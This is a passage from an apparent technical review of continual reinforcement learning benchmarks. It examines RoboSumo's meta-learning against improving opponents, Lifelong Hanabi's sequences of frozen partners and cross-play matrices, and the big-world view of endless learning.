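The objection is therefore largely right about skill building. But because fixed tasks don't change, experimenters can return to them at any time to check how closely they are related. They can retest an agent on an old game, train a new agent on the same game for comparison, or remove a task from the sequence to see what difference it makes. Wołczyk and colleagues could measure transfer between every pair of tasks only because they could run each task as often as they liked.

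The measured transfer still depended on how the switch between tasks worked. When Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on a task and then "switched" it to the same task, transfer was sometimes small. At every switch, their setup emptied the agent's store of experience and made the agent start again with random actions, and training on those actions damaged what it had already learned. Transfer improved when they kept the old experience or let the agent explore with its current policy.

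## Robot wrestling against opponents that improve: RoboSumo

In a sequence of games or robot tasks, the experimenter decides what comes next and when. An opponent can also create change, because tactics that beat it while it is weak may fail once it improves. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) tests the same learning methods on both kinds of change. In one environment, a six-legged robot gradually loses the use of two legs. In the other, RoboSumo, a simulated robot wrestles another for many rounds while its opponent improves.

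The RoboSumo paper calls the problem continuous adaptation and describes it as narrower than lifelong learning. The agent faces a single task that keeps changing and must adjust from very little experience. The evaluation does not test whether the agent remembers earlier conditions.

### A walker that loses two legs

The walker earns reward in proportion to its speed in a fixed direction. Over seven episodes, the simulator multiplies the torques in one pair of legs by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0, so those legs are limp by the last episode. Six legs make 15 possible pairs. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained on 12 of them and tested on the other three, which were the front, middle and back pairs. Each leg had already failed in four of the training pairs, so the test pairs were new combinations of legs that had each failed before.

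Their method is a form of meta-learning, which means that training improves the way the agent learns as well as what it does. It extends an earlier algorithm called MAML, which searches for starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in condition i with the starting weights θ.
2. It uses that experience to compute new weights, φ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). The loss Lᵢ is the negative of the reward, and α is the step size.
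3. It acts in the next condition, i + 1, with the new weights φ.
4. The algorithm changes θ and α to reduce the loss in step 3.

The quantity to minimize is therefore the average of

Lᵢ₊₁(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

Here the first loss comes from the present condition and the second from the next one, whereas in ordinary MAML both come from the same task. The agent therefore learns to prepare for the next condition. This can work only if experience in one condition is informative about the next. In practice, step 2 consists of three updates, each with its own learned step size.

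During a test, the agent meets each condition only once, so it can't go back and act with its starting weights θ. It acts with its latest weights φ and corrects for the difference by multiplying each episode's contribution by π_θ(τ) / π_φ(τ). This ratio is the probability that the starting policy would produce episode τ, divided by the probability that the policy actually used would produce it.

Every update starts from θ, because training tended to diverge when updates built on one another. The agent stores only the last 3 episodes of walking or 75 of wrestling, so older episodes have no effect on its weights. This prevents it from forgetting its starting skills, but also from building on what it learns during the test.

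Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared this method with three others. The first kept the policy fixed. The second, called tracking, continued training the policy with PPO. The third, RL², used a recurrent network whose internal memory carries over between episodes, so the agent can adapt without changing its weights.

In the first episode, the meta-learner walked more slowly than the others because its starting weights were chosen to be easy to adapt. It caught up after one or two episodes and was well ahead in the sixth and seventh. Tracking did no better than the fixed policy and sometimes did worse.

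More recent work suggests that a robot may not need weight updates to cope with such damage. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on a huge variety of randomly generated robots and gave it a memory of up to about 18 seconds. A real four-legged robot with this policy kept walking on three legs after one knee was locked, although training had included no locked knees. When it fell, it used its memory of the fall to do better on the next attempt. *LocoFormer* uses the same idea as RL², with far more varied training. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) also trained a policy that handles motors losing power and tested it on a 68 kg quadruped.

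### The iterated adaptation game

RoboSumo has three kinds of robot: Ant, Bug and Spider, with four, six and eight legs. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. The winner gains 2,000 points, the loser loses 2,000, and in a draw each robot loses 1,000. The robots also get smaller rewards for approaching and pushing each other. Each robot senses the position of its opponent's body but not the opponent's limbs or speed.

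At first, Bug beat Spider in 90% of matches, and Ant beat Bug in only 25%. Al-Shedivat and colleagues raised Ant's mass from 10 to 13 and Spider's from 10 to 39, which brought every pairing close to even.

In an iterated adaptation game, the same two robots meet for many rounds, and both may update their policies between rounds. For the main test, however, Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained the opponents in advance by self-play, in which a policy practices against itself, and saved a copy of each opponent after every iteration. The game began with version 700 of the opponent and used a later version in each new round.

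A game lasted 100 rounds of three episodes each. These are the percentages of wins in the last 25 rounds, for agents with recurrent networks:

| Agent and opponent | RL² | Tracking | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant against Ant | 24.9 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| Ant against Bug | 21.0 | 15.6 | 34.6 |
| Ant against Spider | 24.8 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
| Bug against Ant | 33.5 | 26.6 | 39.5 |
| Bug against Bug | 28.6 | 21.2 | 43.7 |
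| Bug against Spider | 45.8 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Spider against Ant | 40.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 |
| Spider against Bug | 38.4 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| Spider against Spider | 33.9 | 42.2 | 46.7 |

In most pairings, the meta-learners improved within about 100 episodes, while the other methods often got worse as the opponent improved. Meta-learning came first in eight of the nine pairings and averaged 43%, compared with 33% for tracking and 32% for RL². In every pairing, the meta-learner's 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the better alternative, so the consistency across pairings is more convincing than any single result.

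In *Meta learning for wrestling*, OpenAI's summary of the work, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues say that a meta-learner can quickly defeat a stronger opponent. But the meta-learners won more than half their matches in only one pairing. Matches can also end in a draw, so the meta-learners may still have won more than they lost in some of the other pairings.

### How fast the opponent changes

How the methods rank depends on how much experience the agent gets before the opponent changes. Al-Shedivat and colleagues varied this from 3 to 90 episodes per round. With more than 50, tracking had enough data to learn properly during the game and could compete with opponents it had never met in training. The meta-learner performed about the same at every setting, as expected of a method that always takes three steps from the same starting point.

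The agent had three episodes, while Al-Shedivat and colleagues write that its opponents had 90 episodes of self-play for each iteration, thirty times as much practice. But their appendix gives 32,000 episodes for a training iteration, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Whichever figure is right, the benchmark's designers set the speed of change, and that setting strongly affects which method wins.

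Meta-learning failed when the opponent changed too much between iterations. When an Ant trained against an opponent that took more than four learning steps per iteration, its reward was still below zero at the end of training. The method works against an opponent that improves gradually but may fail against one that suddenly changes its style.

### Ranking 105 agents

In another experiment, both robots really did adapt to each other. Al-Shedivat and colleagues took 105 agents, covering the three bodies, seven combinations of network and adaptation method, and five stages of training. They played 1,000 games of 100 rounds between random pairs and rated the agents with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players from their wins and losses. These are some of the top ratings:

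| Agent | Network | Adaptation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Recurrent | Meta-learning | 31.7 |
| Ant | Recurrent | Meta-learning | 30.8 |
| Bug | Recurrent | Tracking | 29.1 |
| Ant | Recurrent | RL² | 28.6 |
| Ant | Recurrent | None | 28.4 |
| Bug | No memory | Meta-learning | 23.4 |
| Ant | No memory | Meta-learning | 21.6 |

Meta-learners did best both among agents with memory and among those without, but memory made a bigger difference than the adaptation method. Based on the ratings, the recurrent Ant with no adaptation would beat the best meta-learner without memory 77% of the time. During a match, a network with memory can infer how its opponent fights, so some of the apparent learning between rounds may be unnecessary.

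Each agent played only about 19 games on average, and the ratings reflect both body and method. No Spider made the top five among recurrent agents, even though the extra mass had made the bodies evenly matched when agents did not adapt.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues then made ten copies of each agent and simulated evolution by removing losers and duplicating winners. After ten generations, meta-learners dominated the population. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how well an agent adapts to any particular opponent, because the mix of opponents changes as the population evolves.

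### Is an improving opponent a synthetic change?

Nekoei and colleagues included RoboSumo in their complaint about synthetic modifications. The complaint fits the walker, since the experimenters scheduled its leg failures, but it fits RoboSumo less well. Nekoei and colleagues describe RoboSumo by the robots' anatomy, yet the designers chose the bodies and adjusted their masses before the contest began, and a robot's body stays the same throughout a game. The change from round to round is in the opponent's policy.

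"Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning" argues for Lifelong Hanabi on the grounds that learning among several agents is naturally non-stationary, and it counts even a sequence of fixed partners as a source of change. By that standard, RoboSumo's opponents are a source of change too.

A better reason for calling the main test artificial is that the opponent's improvement was recorded in advance. Each version's abilities came from self-play, and nobody had to design its tactics. But the next version arrived on schedule whether the agent had won, lost or stood still, so the change was exogenous, like the failing legs.

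Replaying saved opponents makes the comparison fair, because every method faces the same series. It also prevents the agent from influencing what its opponent learns. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "contrived setup" and show that a method relying on it can go wrong against an opponent that reacts.

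Their example is a game in which each player picks a number, x for the agent and y for the opponent. The agent receives xy and the opponent receives −xy. Suppose the opponent starts at y = 1 and both players take one learning step of size 0.1. The agent moves to x + 0.1, the opponent moves to 1 − 0.1x, and the agent's payoff becomes

(x + 0.1)(1 − 0.1x)

The best starting value is about x = 5, which yields a payoff of about 2.5. But an agent that ignores its effect on the opponent and treats the opponent's next number as fixed will keep raising x during training as long as that number is positive. It ends up at x = 10, where the opponent moves to 0 and the payoff is 0, less than the 0.1 it would have got by starting at x = 0.

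Kim, Liu and colleagues add a term to the meta-learning update that accounts for this effect. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, their method collected a total reward of 13.8, compared with 6.1 for Al-Shedivat and colleagues' method. When two agents shared control of one running robot and received the same reward, the extra term made little difference. Reactions therefore seem to matter most when the players' interests conflict, as they do in wrestling.

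They also tried RoboSumo but could not reproduce the original results with the default reward settings. Training was very sensitive to the balance among the smaller rewards for approaching and pushing. This is a serious weakness in a benchmark, because a difference between two methods might come from how well those rewards suit each method.

### Opponents that learn during the match

The later paper *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) did use RoboSumo with opponents that react. It describes such contests as active Markov games, in which every agent updates its policy after each step using what just happened, so the change is endogenous.

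The FURTHER method estimates how the opponent is learning and aims for the highest average reward in the long run. In a simple game where two players earn something only if they make the same choice, but prefer different ones, it kept making its preferred choice and earned nothing until the opponent switched. This would have been pointless against a recorded opponent, which would not have switched in response.

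In RoboSumo, two Ant robots learned while fighting each other. FURTHER won 60.6% of its matches against a method that also models the opponent's learning but gives less weight to distant rewards, and 63.9% against one that assumes the opponent will stay the same. This advantage is clear but moderate. Because the two figures are similar, modeling the opponent's learning seems to have helped the first of these weaker methods only a little.

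Much of the research on opponents that react still uses far simpler games. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule that influences opponents using only the agent's own experience, without access to the opponents' policies or rewards. The rule ranked first on average in a tournament of four games with two choices per player and one small grid game.

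Wins are also harder to interpret when both sides learn, because a rising win rate may mean that the agent is improving or that its opponent is getting worse. *HARL-A* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a newer robot-sumo benchmark by testing agents against a fixed early policy, even if they trained against opponents that were learning. This makes results easier to compare, but an agent can score well by exploiting that policy's weaknesses.

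HARL-A may also be a more practical starting point for new experiments. It supports teams of different robots and lets researchers train both sides together, alternate between them, or keep one side fixed. OpenAI has archived the RoboSumo code and expects no further updates. Saving more versions of an opponent is easy, but the extra versions add useful change only while self-play keeps producing new tactics.

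## Changing the partner and leaving the game alone: Lifelong Hanabi

Whereas the agent's opponent in RoboSumo keeps improving, the agent in Lifelong Hanabi plays a cooperative card game with one partner after another. The rules never change, but each partner has its own way of playing, so habits that worked with the last partner may fail with the next. Nekoei and colleagues claimed that the benchmark is hard, that the relation between its tasks can be measured, and that it can be extended without synthetic modifications.

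### A game of hints

Hanabi won the Spiel des Jahres, the German prize for the best board game, in 2013. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI because players have to work out what their partners mean. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. They can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

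- Give a hint, which points out all of another player's cards of one color or one rank. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it comes next in its stack, the team scores a point. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

A perfect score is 25. By the official rules, a team that loses all three lives scores nothing.

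Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card in your hand, you can guess that it is playable, because they would have little reason to mention it otherwise.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse, which uses one hint to get two cards played. Suppose Ann tells Carl that he has a 2. The card is red, and nobody has played the red 1. Bob, whose turn comes before Carl's, sees that Carl is about to play the 2 by mistake. He concludes that he must be holding a red 1 that Ann can see, and he plays it. Carl can then play his 2.

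### Why separately trained agents misunderstand each other

Agents usually learn Hanabi by self-play, and the copies of an agent can settle on any code that works. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hint about blue that means "play your first card from the left." Bard and colleagues found that one of their agents used color hints to mark the fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the choice of color to show which card to play.

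*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a simpler game. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together agree on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Agents from separate training runs have probably agreed on different levers, so together they score about 1/9 of a point on average. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

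Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent with a partner that sees a randomly relabeled version of the game. In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the colors. A code in which blue means "first card" then stops working, because the partner may see blue as red.

Bard and colleagues paired eleven agents with one another in two-player games. Each agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply when different agents played together. Some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others.

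### A pool of a hundred partners

Nekoei and colleagues turned this failure into a source of tasks. They trained more than 100 agents by self-play, using ten training methods that combine a few ingredients:

- In independent Q-learning (IQL), each player learns on its own and treats its partner as part of the environment.
- In value decomposition networks (VDN), the players learn together, by adding their separate estimates of future reward into one estimate for the team.
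- With the simplified action decoder (SAD), each player also sees, during training, which move its partner considers best, even when the partner tries something else.
- Other-play (OP) shuffles the colors.
- An auxiliary task (AUX) trains the agent to predict its own hidden cards.

For each method, agents were trained with five network designs and two random seeds. Then 100 agents each played 5,000 games with each partner, and their average scores make up a table called the cross-play matrix. Its diagonal shows how well each agent plays with itself, and the other entries show how well it plays with the other agents.

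One agent from the pool, trained with IQL, becomes the learner. It trains with one partner at a time for a fixed period, and only the learner's policy changes. The easy and hard settings each have five partners, and the learner starts with much lower scores in the hard setting. Three of the hard partners are VDN agents, and the other two combine other-play with VDN or IQL. After training, the learner also plays with agents it did not train with.

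### Five partners in a row

These results are from the hard setting, averaged over five runs and scaled so that 25 points in Hanabi equals 1. All the learners use a version of DQN with memory. Nekoei and colleagues trained them with two optimizers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Unlike Adam, SGD does not rescale the gradient for each weight. ER is experience replay, which here uses stored games from earlier partners.

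| Method | Adam: final score | Adam: forgetting | Adam: best scores | SGD: final score | SGD: forgetting | SGD: best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| EWC | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Online EWC | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| ER | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A-GEM | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
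| Multi-task | 0.70 | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0 | – |

The "best scores" columns are calculated from the published figures. Forgetting is averaged over the first four of the five partners, so adding four-fifths of it to the final average score gives the average the learner would have if it had kept its best score with every partner.

With Adam, the naive learner scored about 22 points out of 25 with each partner, but then lost an average of 15 points with the first four. Online EWC had the highest final score of the sequential methods, 0.55, or about 14 points. It forgot much less than the naive learner but learned somewhat less from each partner.

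With SGD, the choice of method hardly mattered. All the final scores fall between 0.47 and 0.52, and the published table gives no margins of error, so ranking them would be unwise. Just switching the optimizer to SGD raised the naive learner's score from 0.39 to 0.52, nearly as much as adding online EWC did. But the SGD learners forgot less partly because they had learned less.

The multi-task run supports this explanation. With SGD, it scored only 0.50, slightly below the naive learner, even though forgetting doesn't affect it. The multi-task score is clearly not the upper bound here that Nekoei and colleagues treat it as. Even with Adam, the multi-task score of 0.70 is well below the 0.87 a learner would get if it still played with each partner as well as the naive learner did just after training with that partner. The same problem arose in Continual World, where PackNet beat the multi-task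 reference.

Nekoei and colleagues also tested the learners after 50 extra updates with the partner in question. This raised the naive Adam learner from 0.39 to 0.52, so it could quickly recover some of what it had lost. The SGD learners gained at most 0.01, another sign that their weights barely moved. A higher learning rate might have changed that. Nekoei and colleagues tried high initial rates that fell during training, but their main comparison doesn't show how each optimizer would do at its best setting.

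The first claim therefore holds for the methods of 2021. Even the best sequential learner scored 8 points below Adam's best results with individual partners. But the results do not show that any of the special methods reliably improves on naive training, because online EWC's advantage disappears with the other optimizer.

### Playing with strangers

Nekoei and colleagues hoped that training with several partners would also teach the learner to play with new ones. They tested the learner with 20 unseen agents, 12 of which came from training methods that neither the learner nor its partners had used. The table gives scores out of 25. The scores before training are calculated from the changes reported in the paper.

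| Agent | With a copy of itself | With agents from its own method | With the 20 unseen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, before | 23.89 | 8.67 | 8.23 |
| IQL, after five partners with ER | 20.91 | 15.73 | 16.32 |
| IQL, after multi-task training | 20.93 | 16.05 | 17.88 |
| IQL + AUX, before | 23.80 | 21.05 | 17.84 |
| IQL + AUX, after five partners with ER | 22.34 | 20.90 | 19.17 |
| SAD + AUX | 23.57 | 20.97 | 18.51 |
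| SAD + AUX + OP | 23.40 | 21.23 | 17.77 |

Training with five partners nearly doubled the IQL agent's score with unfamiliar partners but lowered its score with copies of itself by 3 points. That seems worthwhile for an agent that will have to play with others. The 3-point drop is also a kind of forgetting, but the benchmark's forgetting score doesn't include it because the learner's own copy is not one of the five partners.

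The size of the gain depends on the starting point. Nekoei and colleagues began with the IQL agent that had the lowest cross-play score, so it had a lot of room to improve. The agent with the highest final score, 19.17, had already scored 17.84 before it trained with any of the five partners. Most of its skill with unfamiliar partners therefore came from learning to predict its own cards during pre-training, and training with the five partners added only 1.33 points.

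Nekoei and colleagues gave the rival methods an advantage by reporting, for each one, the agent that did best with those same 20 strangers. The best SAD + AUX agent scored 18.51, while the average was 17.01. However, their online log, *Lifelong Hanabi Experiments*, appears to list only one training run per method for these tests. The difference between 19.17 and 18.51 could easily disappear in a second run, although a gain of 8 points probably would not.

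The learning curves also suggest that too much practice with one partner makes an agent worse with others. When the learner started training with a new partner, its average score with partners it had not yet trained with rose at first, then fell as training continued. Nekoei and colleagues suspect that the learner was overfitting to its current partner.

### What the cross-play matrix measures

Lifelong Hanabi's most useful idea is to use cross-play scores to measure how much a change of partner matters to the agent. A physical difference in gravity or friction doesn't measure this directly. Two agents that score 24 out of 25 together have compatible conventions, while a score of 2 means their conventions are incompatible.

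Such scores also show that agents trained by the same method can play poorly together. The average SAD agent scored only 4.38 with other SAD agents but 8.40 with the mixed group of 20. Choosing partners trained by different methods would therefore not guarantee that they differ more than partners trained by the same method.

In a follow-up, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, used the matrix to measure the diversity of a whole set of partners. With C(i, j) for the score of partners i and j together, and n partners in the set, diversity is

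D = 1 − (average of C(i, j) / 25 over all pairs of different partners)

If five partners average 5 points with one another, D is 0.8. The measure makes sense only if the partners also play well, because two agents that play badly with everyone would count as diverse. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues therefore require each partner to score well with at least one agent, which may be a copy of itself.

Cross-play measures how well two agents play when they first meet, not how easily one can learn to play with the other. The follow-up illustrates this with off-belief learning (OBL), which in its basic form trains agents to take a partner's past moves only literally. In the most diverse set of partners, an OBL agent and an IQL agent started with the same score. The IQL agent was ahead after 20,000 games of practice, but the OBL agent had overtaken it by 200,000. Continual World's pairwise training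 runs measure transfer more directly, but they take far more computation than a cross-play score, which requires only a few thousand games.

A low score also doesn't show which conventions clash, as Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. They instead calculate the exact probability that each card played in Hanabi will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Players who share conventions fail less often than these probabilities predict, and the difference is called the convention gap.

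The gap was 1.6 percentage points for basic OBL agents and 21.7 for the most advanced ones, which may infer more from their partners' moves. It was 26.2 for human players on a website whose community teaches its own conventions. Much of the human advantage came from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch, as in the finesse.

Fukushima and Puphal also stopped the most advanced agents from playing cards in situations where they relied heavily on conventions. Blocking play in one such situation lowered the score only slightly, because the agents conveyed the same meaning in other ways. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the 0.77-point total from blocking each separately. An agent could therefore lose one convention with little effect on its score. In Lifelong Hanabi, measuring the gap after each change of partner might show which conventions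 the learner had kept.

### Adding more partners

For the third claim, the procedure is simple. An experimenter trains another agent by self-play, adds a row and a column to the matrix, and puts the agent in the sequence. The public code, Chandar Lab's *Lifelong Hanabi*, includes the trained agents, the matrix and instructions for adding more agents. Nobody has to invent the new partner's conventions, while someone has to design each new map in CRLMaze.

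But the experiments used only five or ten partners, so they could have missed the kind of late failure that EWC showed in MEAL. Nekoei and colleagues also ordered the partners at random and left the effect of the order to future work.

Simpler settings allow much longer sequences of partners. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), a simulated robot met about 300 partners over 30,000 interactions. When it met the first five again with learning switched off, it could still coordinate with them. The partners all came from a single continuous distribution, so they probably had more in common than Hanabi players with incompatible codes.

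Adding partners does not always add variety. Bard and colleagues found that one of their learning methods produced different conventions in different runs, while another, Rainbow, arrived at nearly the same strategy every time. Using many Rainbow agents as partners would therefore have repeated roughly the same task.

Progress in coordination makes this problem worse. *The Yokai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent methods score almost perfectly when agents from separate runs of the same method play together. These agents would be poor additions to the pool, because a learner that could play with one could play with nearly all of them. An experimenter who wants a hard sequence has to keep using methods that produce incompatible agents, or deliberately train agents to differ. The matrix makes it easy to check whether the resulting agents are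 incompatible.

### Frozen partners on a schedule

A change of partner is not a synthetic modification in the literal sense. Nekoei and colleagues never edit the cards, the rules or the learner's body. The differences between partners come from training and are not set by hand the way a friction coefficient is.

To the learner, though, a frozen partner is part of the environment, so in the notation M(z), z is the partner. Replacing the partner changes the transition probabilities, as replacing the floor does for a walking ant. The experimenter picks the partners and switches them on a schedule, and nothing the learner does affects which partner comes next, so the change is exogenous and the task boundaries are clear. EWC depends on those boundaries, as do the replay methods used here, which store a partner's games when training with that partner ends.

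The learner also needs help from the experimenter. The benchmark makes pre-training optional, but Nekoei and colleagues found it crucial for learning the basics of Hanabi and describe starting from random weights as very hard. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a competent player can adjust to other players, and much less whether an agent can build up its skills over a lifetime.

Nekoei and colleagues argue that learning among several agents is naturally non-stationary because the agents' policies change over time. In their experiments, however, only the learner's policy changes, so the benchmark lacks the most natural source of change in their argument, partners that also learn. They did try such partners, but their preliminary experiments suggested that this was "extremely difficult for current methods." The 2023 follow-up also kept the partners fixed and left learning partners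 to future research.

They can reasonably reply that an agent may have to deal with different partners over its lifetime even if none of them changes. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from several manufacturers that meet in traffic every day. People who play Hanabi online also join teams of strangers. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) formally defines the problem as an endless series of teammates. The agent trains with one group at a time, without access to the earlier ones, but has to remember how to work with all of them. Seen this way, the schedule of partners is a simplified version of something that really happens, just as a sudden change in friction is a simplified version of a robot walking onto ice.

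This reply justifies changing the partner, but frozen partners are still a major simplification. A human partner who sees that a hint has failed may give a different one next time, whereas with a frozen partner only the learner can adjust. Partners that use arbitrary codes from self-play are also strange models of the people an agent might meet. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers more realistic partners, trained to imitate people, and records of 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. A sequence of such partners would bring the benchmark closer to its stated purpose, even if the experimenter still decided when to switch.

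The task also may not require endless learning. The learner's network has memory, so in principle one fixed policy could recognize a partner from its first few moves and then use the right conventions. With Adam, multi-task training produced a single policy that averaged 17.5 points with all five hard partners. Bard and colleagues' original proposal for testing agents with strangers relied on this kind of recognition. The agent would watch ten games between copies of its new teammate, play one game with it, and then have its memory erased. Continued learning is necessary only if the agent keeps meeting partners whose conventions it can't work out from what it already knows.

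### From remembering partners to adapting quickly

The 2023 follow-up moved away from task sequences. It asks how quickly an agent can adapt to one new partner, and measures this with adaptation regret, the total number of points lost along the way:

regret = T × C* − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T)

Here C₁ is the expected score in the first game of practice, T is the number of games, and C* is the best possible score, usually set to 25. An agent that scores 10 in each of its first 1,000 games and 20 in each of the next 1,000 has a regret of 15,000 + 5,000 = 20,000 points.

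All the methods that Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues tested needed millions of games to adapt well to partners trained with other methods. As in Lifelong Hanabi, the training settings made a big difference. Updating the network more often per game helped, up to a point, and so did a slightly higher learning rate.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025), from the same lab, varied the number of players during training. The standard input and list of actions change completely between a two-player game and a five-player one, so the researchers rewrote both as text to let the same network handle any number of players. This also creates change within the official rules, since Hanabi allows two to five players. But they trained on the different team sizes together, so their experiments provide little evidence about forgetting.

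Hanabi remains a popular test of cooperation. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to study whether language models can coordinate with unfamiliar partners. But Lifelong Hanabi doesn't seem to have become the standard lifelong learning benchmark that Nekoei and colleagues hoped for. Sudhakar and colleagues cite it as a way of training agents with a varied population, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) lists it among papers on coordination. Tomilin and colleagues credit it with treating play with unfamiliar teammates as a continual learning problem, but they leave it out of their table of benchmarks and call MEAL the first benchmark for continual multi-agent learning. They describe Continual World, by contrast, as one of the most widely adopted benchmarks in the field.

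The code's age may be part of the reason, since Chandar Lab tested it with Python 3.7 and PyTorch 1.5.1, both long out of date. A researcher in 2026 can instead change partners in MEAL, which runs much faster, though its partner experiment also uses frozen agents in a fixed order.

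## Endless grid worlds: Jelly Bean World and Forager

Lifelong Hanabi needs an experimenter to keep supplying new partners. A very large world might supply novelty on its own, because an agent that can neither see nor remember all of it will always run into something unfamiliar. This idea underlies the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed presented in a 2023 talk and developed with Richard Sutton in a paper the following year. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the hypothesis is that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Javed concluded that the most promising methods for such worlds are computationally efficient algorithms that keep learning.

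Suppose an agent wanders among 1,000 valleys, and in each valley either the red or the blue mushrooms are edible. The answers never change. If the agent could remember all 1,000, it would eventually have nothing left to learn. With room for only one answer, it does best to learn which mushrooms are edible in each new valley and overwrite what it knew about the last one, so it keeps learning forever even though its world is fixed.

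In most benchmarks, the agent is larger than its environment. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that an Atari game needs only 128 bytes of working memory and 4 kilobytes for the program, while the standard DQN network has over 1.7 million adjustable weights. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) proposed a research program for the opposite case, in which agents face a "vastly more complex world" and learn at every time step, without special training periods.

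### When the best agents never stop learning

The informal definition of continual reinforcement learning, that the best agents never stop learning, leaves open what it means to stop. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make it precise with four ideas:

- An agent is any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action.
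- A basis is a set of agents that the designer treats as possible fixed solutions, such as every way of setting the weights of a particular network.
- A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience, as gradient descent does when it updates the weights. The basis "generates" an agent if some learning rule reproduces the agent's behavior.
- An agent "reaches" the basis if there is a possible history after which it behaves like one member forever.

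Let Λ be the set of agents the designer can choose from, e the environment, and v(λ, e) the performance of agent λ. The best agents are

Λ* = arg max v(λ, e) over all λ in Λ

The problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if no agent in Λ* ever reaches the basis.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with ten small grid worlds that differ in their walls and rewards. At each step, the current grid world has a 0.1% chance of switching to another, and the agent isn't told which one it is in. They compared two versions of Q-learning, the simpler method behind DQN. One kept a constant learning rate, while the other reduced its rate to zero and so settled on a fixed policy. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning collected more reward. The example uses the kind of artificial switching that critics of benchmarks complain about, so the definition doesn't favor natural change over artificial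 change.

Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the basis. In the valleys, an agent that switches between "always eat red" and "always eat blue" never settles on either. But if the basis includes the rule "eat whichever color was good last time," the same agent has followed one fixed rule all along. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a trivial exception, every continual problem becomes an ordinary one under some choice of basis. They reply that any definition of learning needs some reference point, and that in practice limits on memory and computing power narrow the choice. This is fair, but giving an agent more memory can still turn a continual problem into an ordinary one.

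They also prove that no algorithm can determine in every case whether an agent will reach a basis. Benchmark designers therefore have to rely on experiments, such as stopping an agent's learning midway to see whether its performance drops.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue for a more radical break in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They call Markov decision processes, optimal policies, expected total reward and episodic benchmarks "antithetical" to the field's goals.

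### Proposals for a big world simulator

In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) object that most synthetic benchmarks create change by altering existing data abruptly at set times. Their examples come from image classification, but the description also fits many of the reinforcement learning benchmarks above. They propose two criteria for a simulator to count as a big world.

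The first is that a bigger agent should always do substantially better. Let c be the agent's capacity, meaning how much information about its past it can hold, and let L(c) be the lowest prediction error possible at that capacity. The error should fall as a power of c:

L(c) ∝ 1 / cᵏ

With k = 1, increasing an agent's capacity tenfold cuts its error to a tenth, however large the agent already is, whereas in existing benchmarks extra capacity soon stops helping.

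The second criterion is that the best agent of any limited capacity should never stop taking in new information. Kumar and colleagues prefer worlds where this is true only because the agent is limited, so an agent with perfect memory would eventually have nothing new to learn. Benchmarks that draw each new task at random, as Slippery Ant does with friction, don't fit this preference, because each draw gives new information even to an agent that remembers everything.

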